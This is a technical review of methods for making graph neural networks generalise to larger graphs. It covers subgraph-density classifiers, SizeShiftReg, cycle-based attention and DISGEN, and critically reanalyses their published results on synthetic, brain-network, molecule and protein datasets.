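In the model, two hidden causes produce each graph, a graphon and the environment. The graphon is the limit object from the theory of Levin and colleagues, and it serves here as a rule for sampling graphs of any size.

The rule sets the label, apart from random noise, and the environment sets the number of nodes. Each node then gets a random type, and each pair of nodes gets an edge with the probability that the rule gives for their types. The environment may also affect the node features, but not the rule or the label. Test graphs follow the same rules as training graphs but come from a new environment, and may all have sizes that never occurred in training. CIGA's causal model likewise keeps size out of the part of the graph that determines the label.

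In the simplest case, the rule connects every pair of nodes with the same probability $p$, and the label is $p$. A graph with 80 nodes and $p=0.5$ has about 1,580 edges, while one with 140 nodes and $p=0.2$ has about 1,946. A classifier trained only on 80-node graphs can infer $p$ from the number of edges. If it does, it will overestimate $p$ on larger graphs.

In this model, the number of nodes alone does not help predict the label, because the environment and the rule are independent. It helps only when combined with the number of edges, which depends on both. Bevilacqua and colleagues call the resulting error shortcut learning. It arises under a pure covariate shift, unlike the shortcut in GOOD's concept splits.

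A classifier can safely ignore size only if the label does not depend on size, directly or through a common cause. The rule must also give the same edge probabilities at every size, so a graph with twice as many nodes has roughly twice the average degree. This condition is much more restrictive, and molecules clearly violate it. If the nodes have features, their distribution given the rule must also be the same in every environment.

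### Subgraph densities

Under these conditions, the share of small node subsets that form a given shape hardly depends on the size of the graph. For a small graph $F$ with $k$ nodes, this share is the induced homomorphism density:

$$t_{\text{ind}}(F, G) = \frac{\text{number of } k\text{-node subsets of } G \text{ that form } F}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

"Induced" means that the missing edges have to match too, so a triangle doesn't also count as a three-node path. The idea comes from *Limits of dense graph sequences* (Lovász and Szegedy, 2004), whose definition differs by a constant factor for each $F$.

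In a graph made of a triangle with nodes A, B and C and a fourth node, T, attached to C, there are four ways to choose three nodes. One choice gives a triangle, two give a path (A–C–T and B–C–T), and one gives a single edge (A–B, with T unconnected). The triangle density is therefore 1/4 and the path density 1/2.

In random graphs with edge probability $p$, three nodes form a triangle with probability $p^3$, whatever the size of the graph. With $p = 0.2$, the expected values are:

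| Nodes | Subsets of three nodes | Triangles | Triangle density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,140 | 9.1 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 1,294 | 0.008 |

The number of triangles grows by a factor of 142, while the average density stays the same. The density of an individual graph typically differs from this average by about 0.004 at 20 nodes and 0.0007 at 100, so a single small graph gives only a rough estimate of the average.

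Bevilacqua and colleagues extend a bound by Lovász and Szegedy to show that the densities of two graphs from the same rule are close. If $\Gamma$ is the list of densities for all connected graphs with up to $k$ nodes, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the length of that list, then for graphs with $n_1$ and $n_2$ nodes

$$P\big(\lVert \Gamma(G_1) - \Gamma(G_2) \rVert_\infty > \epsilon\big) \le 2|\mathcal{F}|\left(e^{-\epsilon^2 n_1/8k^2} + e^{-\epsilon^2 n_2/8k^2}\right)$$

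The double bars denote the largest difference in any position. The bound is very loose. With $k=5$ there are 31 shapes, and each graph needs about 156,000 nodes before the bound guarantees differences below 0.1 with 95% probability. At the sizes in the experiments, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, although the triangle example suggests that the real differences are small. Maehara and NT have a comparable result for sampled neighbourhoods in graphs from a single graphon. It requires the smaller graphs to have at least $2^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ nodes, which is also far more than the graphs in any dataset here have.

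A larger $k$ captures more of the structure but loosens the bound, so small training graphs force a choice between detail and stability.

### From densities to a classifier

The simplest representation, called one-hot, gives each shape its own position in a vector and stores that shape's density there. A small neural network predicts the label from this vector.

In another version, a GIN processes every small shape separately, and the network adds up the results with the densities as weights:

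$$\Gamma_{\text{GIN}}(G) = \sum_{F} t_{\text{ind}}(F, G)\; \text{READOUT}\big(\text{GIN}(F)\big)$$

The last version replaces GIN with relational pooling, which numbers the nodes in different orders so that the network can distinguish shapes that GIN can't. For practical reasons, the experiments use only connected shapes with exactly $k$ nodes, where $k$ is 4 or 5.

The GIN inside this formula never processes more than five nodes at a time, however large the graph is. None of those nodes can have 100 neighbours, and all their $d$-patterns are familiar as long as all the shapes occurred in training. The weighted sum also keeps the activations in a stable range, so we can't tell from a good score on larger graphs which problem the densities solved.

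Normalising a network by powers of $n$ does not always keep its outputs stable. In Levin and colleagues' triangle-density task, a normalised version of 2-IGN, a network that works on pairs of nodes, gave diverging outputs in tests on graphs of up to 2,000 nodes.

For node features that change with the environment, Bevilacqua and colleagues add a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for two copies of a shape with different features. The penalty discourages any difference that doesn't help predict the training labels. If distinguishing red nodes from blue ones doesn't help, for example, the network learns to treat them alike.

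### Using training sizes as environments

When the training graphs come in several sizes, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) offers another approach. Bevilacqua and colleagues treat each range of similar sizes as one environment and add the penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. If $R_e$ is the loss in environment $e$ and $\Phi$ is the network, training minimises

$$\sum_e \left( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_w R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2 \right)$$

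The dummy number $w$ multiplies the network's output. The penalty is positive if scaling the output up or down would lower the loss for at least one range of sizes, because the same final step is then not optimal for every range.

IRM can't work if the training graphs are all the same size. Bevilacqua and colleagues point out that even with several sizes, IRM gives no guarantee for sizes outside the training range if the network is nonlinear.

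### Random graphs with an unknown edge probability

In the first task, the classifier predicts whether $p$ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The training set has only 80 graphs, which either all have 80 nodes or are a mixture of 70-node and 80-node graphs. The test set has 100 graphs with 140 nodes each. The table gives test accuracies in percent for this task and the next two.

| Classifier | Edge probability, one training size | Edge probability, two training sizes | Coloured blocks, one training size | Brain networks |
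|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 64 | 65 | 64 | 36 |
| GIN, mean readout | 63 | 61 | 85 | 43 |
| GIN with IRM | – | 66 | – | – |
| GCN | 88 | 87 | 62 | 55 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel | 1 | 30 | 57 | 40 |
| Graphlet counting kernel | 100 | 100 | 43 | 60 |
| Densities, one-hot | 100 | 100 | 50 | 72 |
| Densities with GIN | 100 | 100 | 98 | 68 |
| Densities with relational pooling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71 |

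In the edge-probability task, every method in the table scores 100% on new graphs of the training sizes, but only the methods based on densities still do on graphs with 140 nodes. One of these is the graphlet counting kernel, which compares the same densities as the one-hot version. A graph kernel measures how similar two graphs are, and a standard classifier then uses that similarity, so the densities are enough for this task without a GNN.

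GIN's score is about what a rule based on average degree could achieve. At 80 nodes, the three classes have average degrees of about 16, 40 and 63, so cut-offs halfway between them lie near 28 and 51. At 140 nodes, the degrees are about 28, 70 and 111, so the same cut-offs classify $p=0.8$ correctly and $p=0.5$ incorrectly, while graphs with $p=0.2$ fall almost exactly on the lower cut-off. The rule scores between 33% and 67%, depending on exactly where that cut-off lies.

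The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which compares how many nodes carry each label in the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, is wrong almost every time. After one round of the test, those labels are the nodes' degrees. A large graph with $p=0.5$ has degrees around 70, and the training graphs with the closest degrees are those with $p=0.8$, so the kernel is likely to choose the wrong class.

IRM makes no difference, probably because a network can classify perfectly in both environments by counting edges, which leaves the penalty almost nothing to correct. The classes have about 483, 1,208 and 1,932 edges at 70 nodes, and about 632, 1,580 and 2,528 at 80 nodes, so cut-offs at 900 and 1,750 edges separate them at both sizes.

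A count-only rule can also solve the task easily if it has the right form, because $2m/(n(n-1))$ estimates $p$ at any size. A "size-invariant" classifier can therefore still use counts here. The densities divide the counts by the right power of $n$ in advance, and no network could learn that power from graphs of a single size.

### Blocks with changing colours

In the second task, each graph has two blocks of nodes. Two nodes in the same block have an edge with probability 0.2, and the label indicates whether two nodes in different blocks have an edge with probability 0.1 or 0.3. Training graphs have 20 nodes and test graphs have 40. In the training graphs, 90% of the nodes in the first block are red and the rest are blue, while 90% of those in the second block are green and the rest are yellow. The test graphs reverse these proportions.

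The one-hot densities fail here because they treat differently coloured copies of a shape as different shapes. In training, 59% of random five-node sets contain only the common colours, but at test time only one in 100,000 does. The GNN versions use the colour penalty and score 98% and 100%.

Bevilacqua and colleagues don't report a GIN with the same penalty, or one that sees no colours, so the results don't show how much the densities contribute. A much simpler rule, a threshold on the fraction of node pairs joined by an edge, might also be enough. If the blocks are of equal size, that fraction is about 15% or 25%, depending on the label, at both 20 and 40 nodes. A threshold of 20% would then classify about 97% of the small graphs correctly and nearly all of the large ones.

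Two further versions add a second training size, 14 nodes in one and 30 in the other. GIN's accuracy rises from 64% to 66% with the 14-node graphs and to 74% with the 30-node graphs, and IRM again doesn't improve it. The accuracy of the densities with GIN falls from 98% to 95% and 88% respectively, although the 88% figure varies by 12 points between runs.

### Brain networks with nodes removed

The third task uses brain scans of 71 people with schizophrenia and 74 healthy controls. The networks come from De Domenico, Sasai and Arenas (2016), *Mapping Multiplex Hubs in Human Functional Brain Networks*. Each has 264 nodes, one per brain region, and an edge between two regions if their activity is coordinated enough. Bevilacqua and colleagues set aside 20 networks for testing, 10 from each group, and randomly removed nodes from only the 10 healthy ones. They describe this in the main text as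 a reduction of around 40%, but the sampling can pick the same node twice, so the healthy test networks keep 178 nodes on average, about a third fewer than before.

GIN's accuracy falls from 74% on networks of the original size to 36%, well below guessing. Half the test networks come from patients, and these haven't changed. If GIN still classified 72% of them correctly but misclassified every shrunken healthy network as a patient's, its accuracy would be exactly 36%. This could happen if patients' networks had fewer edges in training, since removing a third of a healthy network's nodes leaves under half its edges.

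The density methods score 68% to 72%, about the same as on networks of the original size. Removing nodes at random almost guarantees this. Five random nodes from a random selection are still five random nodes from the original network, so the expected densities stay the same whether or not brains follow the causal model. Densities might well change when laboratories divide the brain into 500 or 1,000 regions instead of 264, because this splits regions up instead of removing some at random.

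The test set has 20 networks, so each one is worth 5 percentage points. The one-hot version's 72% therefore has a standard error of about 10 points, and the variation between training runs doesn't include this uncertainty because all runs use the same 20 networks. The lead over GIN is large enough to be convincing, unlike the lead over a GCN with a mean readout (65%).

### Molecules and proteins

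For real data, Bevilacqua and colleagues use the split of Yehudai and colleagues, training on the smallest half of the graphs and testing on the largest tenth. For invariant risk minimisation (IRM), they divide the training graphs into two environments, below and above the median size. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC). PNA is a GNN that combines several ways of summarising a node's neighbours.

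| Classifier | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | DD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GIN with IRM | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| PNA with IRM | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Graphlet counting kernel | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Densities, one-hot | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
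| Densities with GIN | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Densities with relational pooling | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The clear advantage seen on the other tasks does not appear here. The densities with GIN score 0.02 higher on average than GIN alone, but scores typically vary by 0.04 to 0.12 between runs. Bevilacqua and colleagues stress that at least one of their two GNN versions is among the best four methods on every dataset except NCI109. With 18 methods compared, at least one of the two would place in the top four by chance about 40% of the time on any one dataset.

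The researchers expected problems with these datasets, which they say violate their causal model. The majority class reverses between small and large graphs, which already shows the violation. In NCI1, one class makes up 62% of the smaller half and 19% of the largest tenth. The researchers argue that every method for unseen sizes depends on an assumption about how graphs change, and that each of these datasets may need its own assumption. They hope others will repeat the test to find out which datasets need a different mechanism.

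*SizeShiftReg* (Buffelli, Liò and Vandin, 2022) also notes that the approach does very well on synthetic graphs but gains less on real ones, where nobody knows the process that generated the data. It proposes a training penalty that works with any GNN and makes no assumptions about that process.

### When graphs are sparse

Molecules don't meet the condition on edge probabilities because their average degree stays roughly constant as they grow. Lovász and Szegedy point out that the density of every shape with at least one edge tends to 0 in sequences of sparse graphs.

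Random graphs with an average degree of 3.8, for example, have about nine triangles at both 20 and 100 nodes, so the triangle density falls from 0.008 to 0.00006. In NCI1, the training molecules average 20 atoms and the test molecules 61. The test molecules have about three times as many connected groups of four atoms but 108 times as many subsets of four, so each density falls by a factor of about 35. Because all the densities shrink together, a classifier could even infer a molecule's size from them.

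An appendix to the paper instead defines the densities as shares of the connected $k$-node subgraphs only, and describes this as common practice. This makes the densities of sparse graphs depend much less on size. In a chain, every connected set of three nodes is a path, so the share is 100% at any length, while the original path density falls from 1.6% at 20 nodes to 0.06% at 100. If the experiments on molecules used this version, vanishing densities can't explain their weak results. The change helps less in random graphs with a fixed average degree, where the triangle share still falls from 7.7% to 1.3%.

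Later work on graphons offers other fixes. *Oracle inequalities for network models and sparse graphon estimation* (2015) describes a model in which all edge probabilities are multiplied by a factor that can shrink as graphs grow. *From Moments to Models* (2025) suggests normalising the densities to account for this factor. For triangles, that means dividing the triangle density by the cube of the edge density, which gives about 1 for both random graphs above. But with only about nine triangles, the result is typically off by a third or more, and it doesn't get more accurate as the graph grows.

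*Subsampling large graphs and invariance in networks* (2017) explains that shrinking all the edge probabilities is the same as deleting edges at random. Molecules don't become sparse that way. If each bond of a six-atom ring survived with probability one half, the whole ring would survive less than 2% of the time. According to *From Moments to Models*, a dense graphon is at best an approximation for datasets such as NCI1.

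*Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (2024) proposes rescaling distances between graphs by $n^2/m$, but only for datasets where this ratio is roughly constant. In NCI1, the ratio is about three times as high for the large molecules as for the small ones. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) covers theory by Maskey and colleagues for graphs whose average degree grows as $n^{1-\alpha}$, a rate that matches molecules only if $\alpha = 1$.

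Sampling neighbourhoods, as Maehara and NT do, looks more promising for molecules, because four random atoms from a large molecule are seldom connected, whereas a random atom and its surroundings always are. Maehara and NT prove that the distribution of such samples converges as the graph grows, for random graphs where every node has the same fixed number of neighbours.

### The cost of a larger $k$

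There are 6 connected shapes with four nodes, 21 with five and 853 with seven, and node features multiply these numbers. With features included, DD contains around 200,000 different four-node subgraphs, of which Bevilacqua and colleagues kept only the 30,000 most common. They observed that graphs share a smaller proportion of their subgraphs when those subgraphs have five or more nodes, so a classifier can apply less of what it learns from one graph to another.

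Exact counting takes up to a minute per graph for shapes of up to five nodes without features. Larger shapes or graphs with features required estimating the densities from samples, which took around 20 minutes for the slowest graphs. Either computation happens once, before training, and can run in parallel, but every new graph also needs it before prediction.

With $k=4$, the setting for all the real datasets, the method can miss structures that matter in chemistry. For example, every connected four-atom subgraph is a chain in both a six-carbon ring and a six-carbon chain, so the two molecules have the same shares of each connected subgraph type. *Tackling Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (2023) reports that information about cycles is crucial for generalising to larger graphs, and that the graph spectrum (a set of eigenvalues that reflects structure) correlates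 strongly with size. This correlation also casts doubt on the assumption that the same rule generates small and large graphs.

### When the label is a count

If the task is to count triangles, densities discard necessary information. A graph with 20 nodes and nine triangles should get the same label as a graph with 100 nodes and nine triangles, but their triangle densities differ by a factor of about 140. The number of triangles is the density times $\binom{n}{3}$, and the representation does not include $n$. Adding $n$ as an input would make the count recoverable but would also let the classifier use size as a shortcut again.

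A label that depends on the presence of a single motif has almost the same problem. One house is one of 53,130 five-node subsets in a 25-node graph, and one of about 75 million in a 100-node graph. Classifying the larger graph means distinguishing a density of about $10^{-8}$ from zero, which is hopeless if the densities are estimated from samples.

Bevilacqua and colleagues exclude such labels by assuming that the label depends only on the rule and on noise. Buffelli and colleagues similarly assume that some properties determine the label and don't depend on size. It may be impossible to test these assumptions on the training data. If every training graph has 80 nodes, the number of triangles is always 82,160 times the triangle density, so a classifier based on either fits the labels equally well.

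## Training remedies tested on small-to-large splits of molecules and proteins

On real molecules and proteins, classifiers based on subgraph densities did little better than an ordinary GIN. Three later remedies change how ordinary GNNs learn and don't require a model of how the graphs were generated. SizeShiftReg compares each training graph with a smaller version of itself. Size-insensitive attention directs the network to cycles, and DISGEN tries to put size and task information into separate vectors.

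### Shrinking the training graphs

Buffelli and colleagues shrink each training graph by coarsening it. An algorithm divides the nodes into groups, replaces each group with a single node, and joins two of the new nodes if any edge ran between their groups. A new node's features are the sum, mean or maximum of the features in its group. In the main experiments, they make versions with 80% and 90% of the original nodes, so an average NCI1 training molecule, which has 20 atoms, gets versions with 16 and 18 nodes.

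The network then computes node embeddings (the vectors after the last layer) for the original graph $G_i$ and for each coarsened version $G_{r,i}$. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{r} \sum_{i} \text{CMD}\big(f_\theta(G_i),\, f_\theta(G_{r,i})\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $\lambda$ is 0.1. CMD, the central moment discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ. For values between $a$ and $b$, it compares the means and then the central moments $c_k$ (variance, skewness and so on) up to the fifth:

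$$\text{CMD}(p,q) = \frac{\lVert E(p)-E(q)\rVert}{|b-a|} + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \frac{\lVert c_k(p)-c_k(q)\rVert}{|b-a|^k}$$

The penalty makes each training epoch about 50% slower but adds no computation at test time. The method needs no large graphs, but it doesn't simulate them either, because coarsening only produces graphs smaller than the training graphs. The test graphs are three to nine times larger than the training graphs on average.

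The properties that determine the label must be independent of size, and they must also survive coarsening. Merging two corners of a triangle, for example, leaves only an edge. If the label is whether a graph contains a triangle, the penalty would then make the network treat a positive and a negative graph alike.

The penalty also doesn't prevent the simplest size shortcut, counting nodes. CMD compares distributions of node embeddings, and graphs with different numbers of nodes can have the same distribution. For example, if a network gives every node the value 1, the original and coarsened graphs have identical distributions and the penalty is zero, but a sum readout still returns the number of nodes, $n$.

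### How large SizeShiftReg's gains are

Buffelli and colleagues train on the smaller half of the graphs in each dataset and test on the largest tenth. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) without and with the penalty, averaged over 50 runs.

| Network | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.17 → 0.25 | 0.15 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.24 → 0.26 |
| GIN | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
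| PNA | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.22 → 0.33 | 0.23 → 0.27 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 30% is relative to low starting values. For GCN, it amounts to about 0.055 in MCC. The standard deviation across training runs is 0.05 to 0.13, but averaging 50 runs reduces the uncertainty to between 0.01 and 0.02. The gains on PROTEINS are much larger than this uncertainty, but those of GCN and GIN on DD are not.

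Every training run is evaluated on the same test set, so repeating the training doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from that set. The PROTEINS test set has 112 graphs, only 11 of them in the rarer class. A classifier that gets 6 of those 11 and 81 of the other 101 right has an MCC of 0.24. Getting two more of the 11 right raises the MCC to 0.36, an increase about as large as GIN's gain.

The baselines also differ between papers. Bevilacqua and colleagues, using the same kind of split and 10 runs, reported 0.25 for plain GIN on NCI1. In the newer experiment by Buffelli and colleagues, plain GIN scores 0.19 and regularised GIN only 0.23. They also reran the density methods, and the version with GIN averages 0.24 over the four datasets, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for the three regularised networks. IRM slightly lowers the averages of GIN and PNA but raises GCN's from 0.19 to 0.22, about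 half the gain from SizeShiftReg.

In the ablations on NCI1, strong simulated size shifts make GIN worse. When it trains with a single ratio of 0.7 or less, its MCC falls to between 0.01 and 0.07, compared with 0.19 with no penalty. If the gains came from learning to ignore size, stronger shifts might be expected to help more, since the test graphs are so much larger. Buffelli and colleagues attribute the drop to heavily coarsened graphs carrying little information, which is plausible for molecules with 20 atoms.

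On PROTEINS, by contrast, keeping only 20% of the nodes reduces an average training protein from 15 nodes to 3, yet GIN still improves from 0.25 to 0.30. Three nodes can't preserve much of a protein's structure, so part of the benefit may come from regularising the network in general, as many penalties do. The choice of coarsening algorithm usually matters little, and simple K-means clustering does about as well as the specialised methods. Spectral clustering is an exception, with GIN scoring 0.08 on NCI1 and 0.07 on NCI109.

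### What changes in the spectrum of a larger molecule

Li, Koutra and Yan (2023), in *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, began by measuring how small and large graphs differ. They used the spectrum, the set of eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the edges:

$$T = (D+I)^{-1/2}(A+I)(D+I)^{-1/2}$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, $D$ holds the nodes' degrees and $I$ is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues always lie between −1 and 1, so they don't simply grow with the size of the graph. For each graph, the researchers measured how far its eigenvalue distribution was from those of the 20 graphs closest in size and from those of all the remaining graphs. Across five biological datasets, the distance to the remaining graphs was 162% to 208% greater than the distance to the 20 closest in size.

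The same comparison for degrees gave a difference of only 10% to 15%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that changing neighbourhoods are not the main problem. This evidence is weak when applied to deeper networks, because degrees are only 1-patterns. Yehudai and colleagues found that the 2-patterns of small and large graphs in PROTEINS overlapped by only about half.

The paper also has a proposition that differing spectra make a network's representations depend on size, but the argument for it shows only the inverse, that a representation won't depend on size if the eigenvalues, the suitably scaled eigenvectors and the scale of the features don't. Differences in the input don't have to affect the representation, for example if the network applies the same factor to every eigenvalue.

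Li and colleagues edited the graphs' cycles to find out which structures caused the differences in spectra between small and large graphs. Large graphs have longer cycles, with an average length of 7.0 compared with 5.6 for small graphs in NCI1, and 6.2 compared with 3.2 in PROTEINS. Removing just enough edges to break all cycles increased the relative difference in spectra by 6 to 53 percentage points. Lengthening cycles in some of the small graphs, so that the average length matched that of the large graphs, reduced it by 31 to 41 points.

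The second result is less convincing than it looks, because lengthening the cycles made similar-sized graphs less alike but left small and large graphs about as far apart as before. In NCI1, the average distance between graphs of different sizes was 0.00566 both before and after the edit, while the distance between graphs of similar size rose from 0.00215 to 0.00242. The other four datasets show the same pattern. Adding the same number of nodes and edges at random also achieved 59% to 80% of the reduction.

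### Attention guided by cycles

Based on this analysis, Li and colleagues give every node two extra features: whether it lies on a cycle, and the average length $\ell_i$ of the cycles it belongs to. They avoid listing every cycle by using a cycle basis, a smallest set of cycles that can be combined to form all the others.

A graph can have several cycle bases. Naphthalene consists of two six-atom rings that share a bond, and its perimeter forms a ten-atom ring. A basis may contain both small rings, or one small ring and the perimeter. With both small rings, the average length of the basis rings containing an atom is 6 for every atom. With one small ring and the perimeter, it is 8 for atoms in that small ring and 10 for the rest. The algorithm that Li and colleagues cite finds a basis, but not necessarily the one with the shortest rings, so the features may depend on the order in which it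 visits the atoms.

If the matrix $C$ holds the two features of every node and $w$ contains two learned weights, the attention values and the final vector for the graph are

$$k = \text{softmax}(Cw) \cdot N, \qquad x^G = \max_i \; k_i x_i$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and the maximum applies to each position of the vector separately. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so an average node gets only $1/N$. Multiplying by $N$ restores the average to 1 at every size.

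This corrects the scale but leaves the attention sensitive to cycles unlike those in training. Suppose training gives the cycle length a weight of 0.3 and the other feature a weight of 0. In a molecule with 20 atoms, 12 of them in six-atom rings, each ring atom gets an attention value of 1.5. In a molecule with 60 atoms, 12 of them in six-atom rings and 20 in one large ring, each atom of the large ring gets about 3.0 and each atom of the small rings only 0.04, because softmax is exponential. If the small rings determine the label, the network gives almost no weight to the atoms it needs to predict it.

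An ordinary GNN wouldn't have this problem. Li and colleagues prove that all nodes in featureless rings of any length have the same $d$-patterns, so the network can't detect a ring's length. Supplying the length gives the network more information, but that input can fall outside the training range.

Size-insensitive attention needs no large graphs for training. It makes no formal assumption about the label, but it can help only if cycles are informative and remain so in larger graphs. Two alternatives in the paper also rely on cycles. One trains the network to predict whether each node lies on a cycle, and the other adds training graphs with lengthened cycles. The second requires some knowledge of the large graphs, because it matches their mean cycle length and its spread.

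### Results when the classes are matched

Li and colleagues changed the evaluation as well as the network. They took training, validation and small test graphs from the smaller half of each dataset. For the large test set, they chose from the largest graphs of each class, taking as many per class as in the small test set. This keeps the majority class the same in both test sets, whereas it reversed in earlier splits. They also repeated training examples from the rarer classes to reduce class imbalance.

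The table gives F1 scores in percent on the large test sets, averaged over five runs. It includes the paper's own reruns of SizeShiftReg and of both versions of CIGA, which searches for a subgraph that determines the label. The last row gives the scores for always answering "class 1", calculated from the published class counts. The paper doesn't specify which class F1 refers to, but the scores only make sense if it is class 1.

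| Method | BBBP | BACE | PROTEINS | NCI1 | NCI109 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.6 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 28.8 | 30.5 | 39.4 |
| GCN, SizeShiftReg | 68.2 | 31.6 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| GCN, CIGA, first version | 66.6 | 28.5 | 54.7 | 40.8 | 25.8 | 43.3 |
| GCN, CIGA, second version | 69.7 | 35.4 | 60.1 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 45.8 |
| GCN, size-insensitive attention | 71.7 | 24.2 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 38.8 | 47.8 |
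| GIN | 66.7 | 23.0 | 50.2 | 44.3 | 33.2 | 43.5 |
| GIN, SizeShiftReg | 68.8 | 21.3 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 35.6 | 46.0 |
| GIN, CIGA, first version | 74.9 | 23.8 | 54.8 | 45.9 | 35.9 | 47.0 |
| GIN, CIGA, second version | 75.8 | 22.4 | 53.4 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 47.1 |
| GIN, size-insensitive attention | 76.0 | 24.4 | 51.4 | 42.8 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Always "class 1" | 93.0 | 50.3 | 75.0 | 54.5 | 54.9 | 65.5 |

Li and colleagues report a gain of up to 8% on test graphs 2 to 10 times larger than the training graphs. This figure is GCN's average gain of 8.4 points, which comes mainly from PROTEINS and the two NCI datasets; on BACE the score falls. Standard deviations over the runs are mostly between 4 and 17 points. With five runs on five datasets, GCN's average gain is about three times its standard error, while GIN's gain of 3.8 points is only about one and a half times its standard error. Size-insensitive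 attention and the second version of CIGA differ by 2 points for GCN and 0.2 for GIN, which is too little to show which method is better.

The results also appear to contain copying errors. On PROTEINS, two different networks with size-insensitive attention have the same score and standard deviation to two decimal places. One of CIGA's published average gains repeats the value from another network and doesn't match its own row.

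Always answering "class 1" gives a higher F1 than every method in the table on every dataset. In the full comparison, which covers six networks and a separate model designed to detect cycles, only three scores exceed it, all on NCI1 and by less than four points. A constant answer can get a high F1, so these results don't show that the networks are worse than useless. But a remedy can also raise F1 just by making a network answer "class 1" more often. On NCI1, randomly guessing "class 1" for a quarter of the large molecules would give an expected F1 of about 30%, and doing so for 60% of them would give about 46%. GCN's F1 rises similarly, from 29% to 46%. Both sets of guesses would have an MCC of about zero, so reporting GCN's MCC could have ruled out the possibility that its F1 rose only because it answered "class 1" more often.

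Matching the number of graphs per class still leaves the classes with different graph sizes. In NCI1, all 115 test molecules of class 1 belong to the largest tenth of the dataset, but only 78 of the 192 in class 0 do. A threshold at that size classifies 75% of the large test set correctly. In PROTEINS, where the larger graphs mostly belong to class 0, a similar threshold classifies 85% correctly. A network can't learn either threshold from the smaller half of the graphs, but size and label are strongly linked in these test sets.

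The scores provide some evidence of whether the networks used size. In NCI1 as a whole, larger molecules more often belong to class 1. If the trend also holds within the training half, a network that learned it would assign nearly all the large molecules to class 1 and score about 55%. GCN scores 29%, so it can't be relying mainly on this rule. On PROTEINS, the corresponding rule would assign all large proteins to class 0 and score zero. GCN scores 41%, well below the 75% for always answering "class 1", so it may have relied partly on size there.

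When the ablation removes the cycle features but keeps the attention, the average gain disappears or turns into a loss for five of the six networks, which supports the claim that cycles matter. PROTEINS is again an exception, because attention without cycle features improves all six networks by 4 to 15 points and does better than attention with cycle features for three of them. The model designed to detect cycles has the best score on large BBBP molecules, 80%, but only 23% on NCI1.

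Li and colleagues also tested the remedy on predicting HIV inhibition, scored by AUC. On large molecules, five of the six networks improve and GIN doesn't change, for an average gain of 3.6 points across all six. Four still score below 50%, which could again be due to a cue whose link with the label reverses. That cue could be size, but checking this would require the sizes of the test molecules in each class.

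### Storing size and task in separate vectors

*Enhancing Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks through Disentangled Representation Learning* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier remedies don't remove enough size information. Its method, DISGEN, aims to keep this information out of the vector used for classification.

DISGEN first trains an ordinary GNN on the small graphs and uses an explanation method to estimate how much each edge contributes to the prediction. It then makes two altered copies of every training graph. One copy loses its most important edges but keeps all its nodes, so its label should change while its size stays the same. The other loses its least important nodes and should keep its label. If the first GNN's prediction changes for this second copy, DISGEN reduces the number of removed nodes by a tenth and tries again.

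A second GNN processes the original and both copies. From its output, one encoder (a small subnetwork) produces a size vector $s$ and another produces a task vector $t$. Let $c_1$ be the cosine similarity between the size vectors of the original and the copy with the same number of nodes, and $c_2$ the similarity between those of the original and the smaller copy. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\log \frac{e^{c_1}}{e^{c_1} + e^{c_2}}$$

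which is lowest when graphs of equal size have similar size vectors and graphs of different sizes don't. The published formula includes another constant, but it cancels. An ordinary classification loss applies to the task vectors of the original and the smaller copy.

What should keep the two kinds of information apart is the decoupling loss. The hidden vectors from which the encoders compute $s$ and $t$ form the rows of two matrices, $H_s$ and $H_t$, for a batch of graphs. DISGEN finds the linear map $P$ that best predicts the size information from the task information and measures the error that remains:

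$$D = \min_P \lVert H_t P - H_s \rVert_F, \qquad \mathcal{L}_d = \frac{1}{D^2}$$

A large $D$ means the task vectors are poor linear predictors of the size vectors, so the model is trained to make $D$ large. The total loss is a weighted sum of all three parts.

$D$ can increase even when $H_s$ and $H_t$ are no better separated. For example, multiplying $H_s$ by 10 makes $D$ ten times larger and the loss a hundred times smaller, although $H_t$ predicts $H_s$ just as well as before. The cosine similarities don't necessarily prevent this, because they ignore vector length. The loss can also miss nonlinear dependence because $P$ is linear, like the dependence between $x$ and $x^2$ in the example for OOD-GNN.

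Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, task and size information can't be separate if a linear map turns one hidden vector into the other almost exactly near some point. They conclude that a larger $D$ makes separation more likely, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The theory also assumes that size and task have distinct underlying causes, which would be wrong for a label that partly depends on size.

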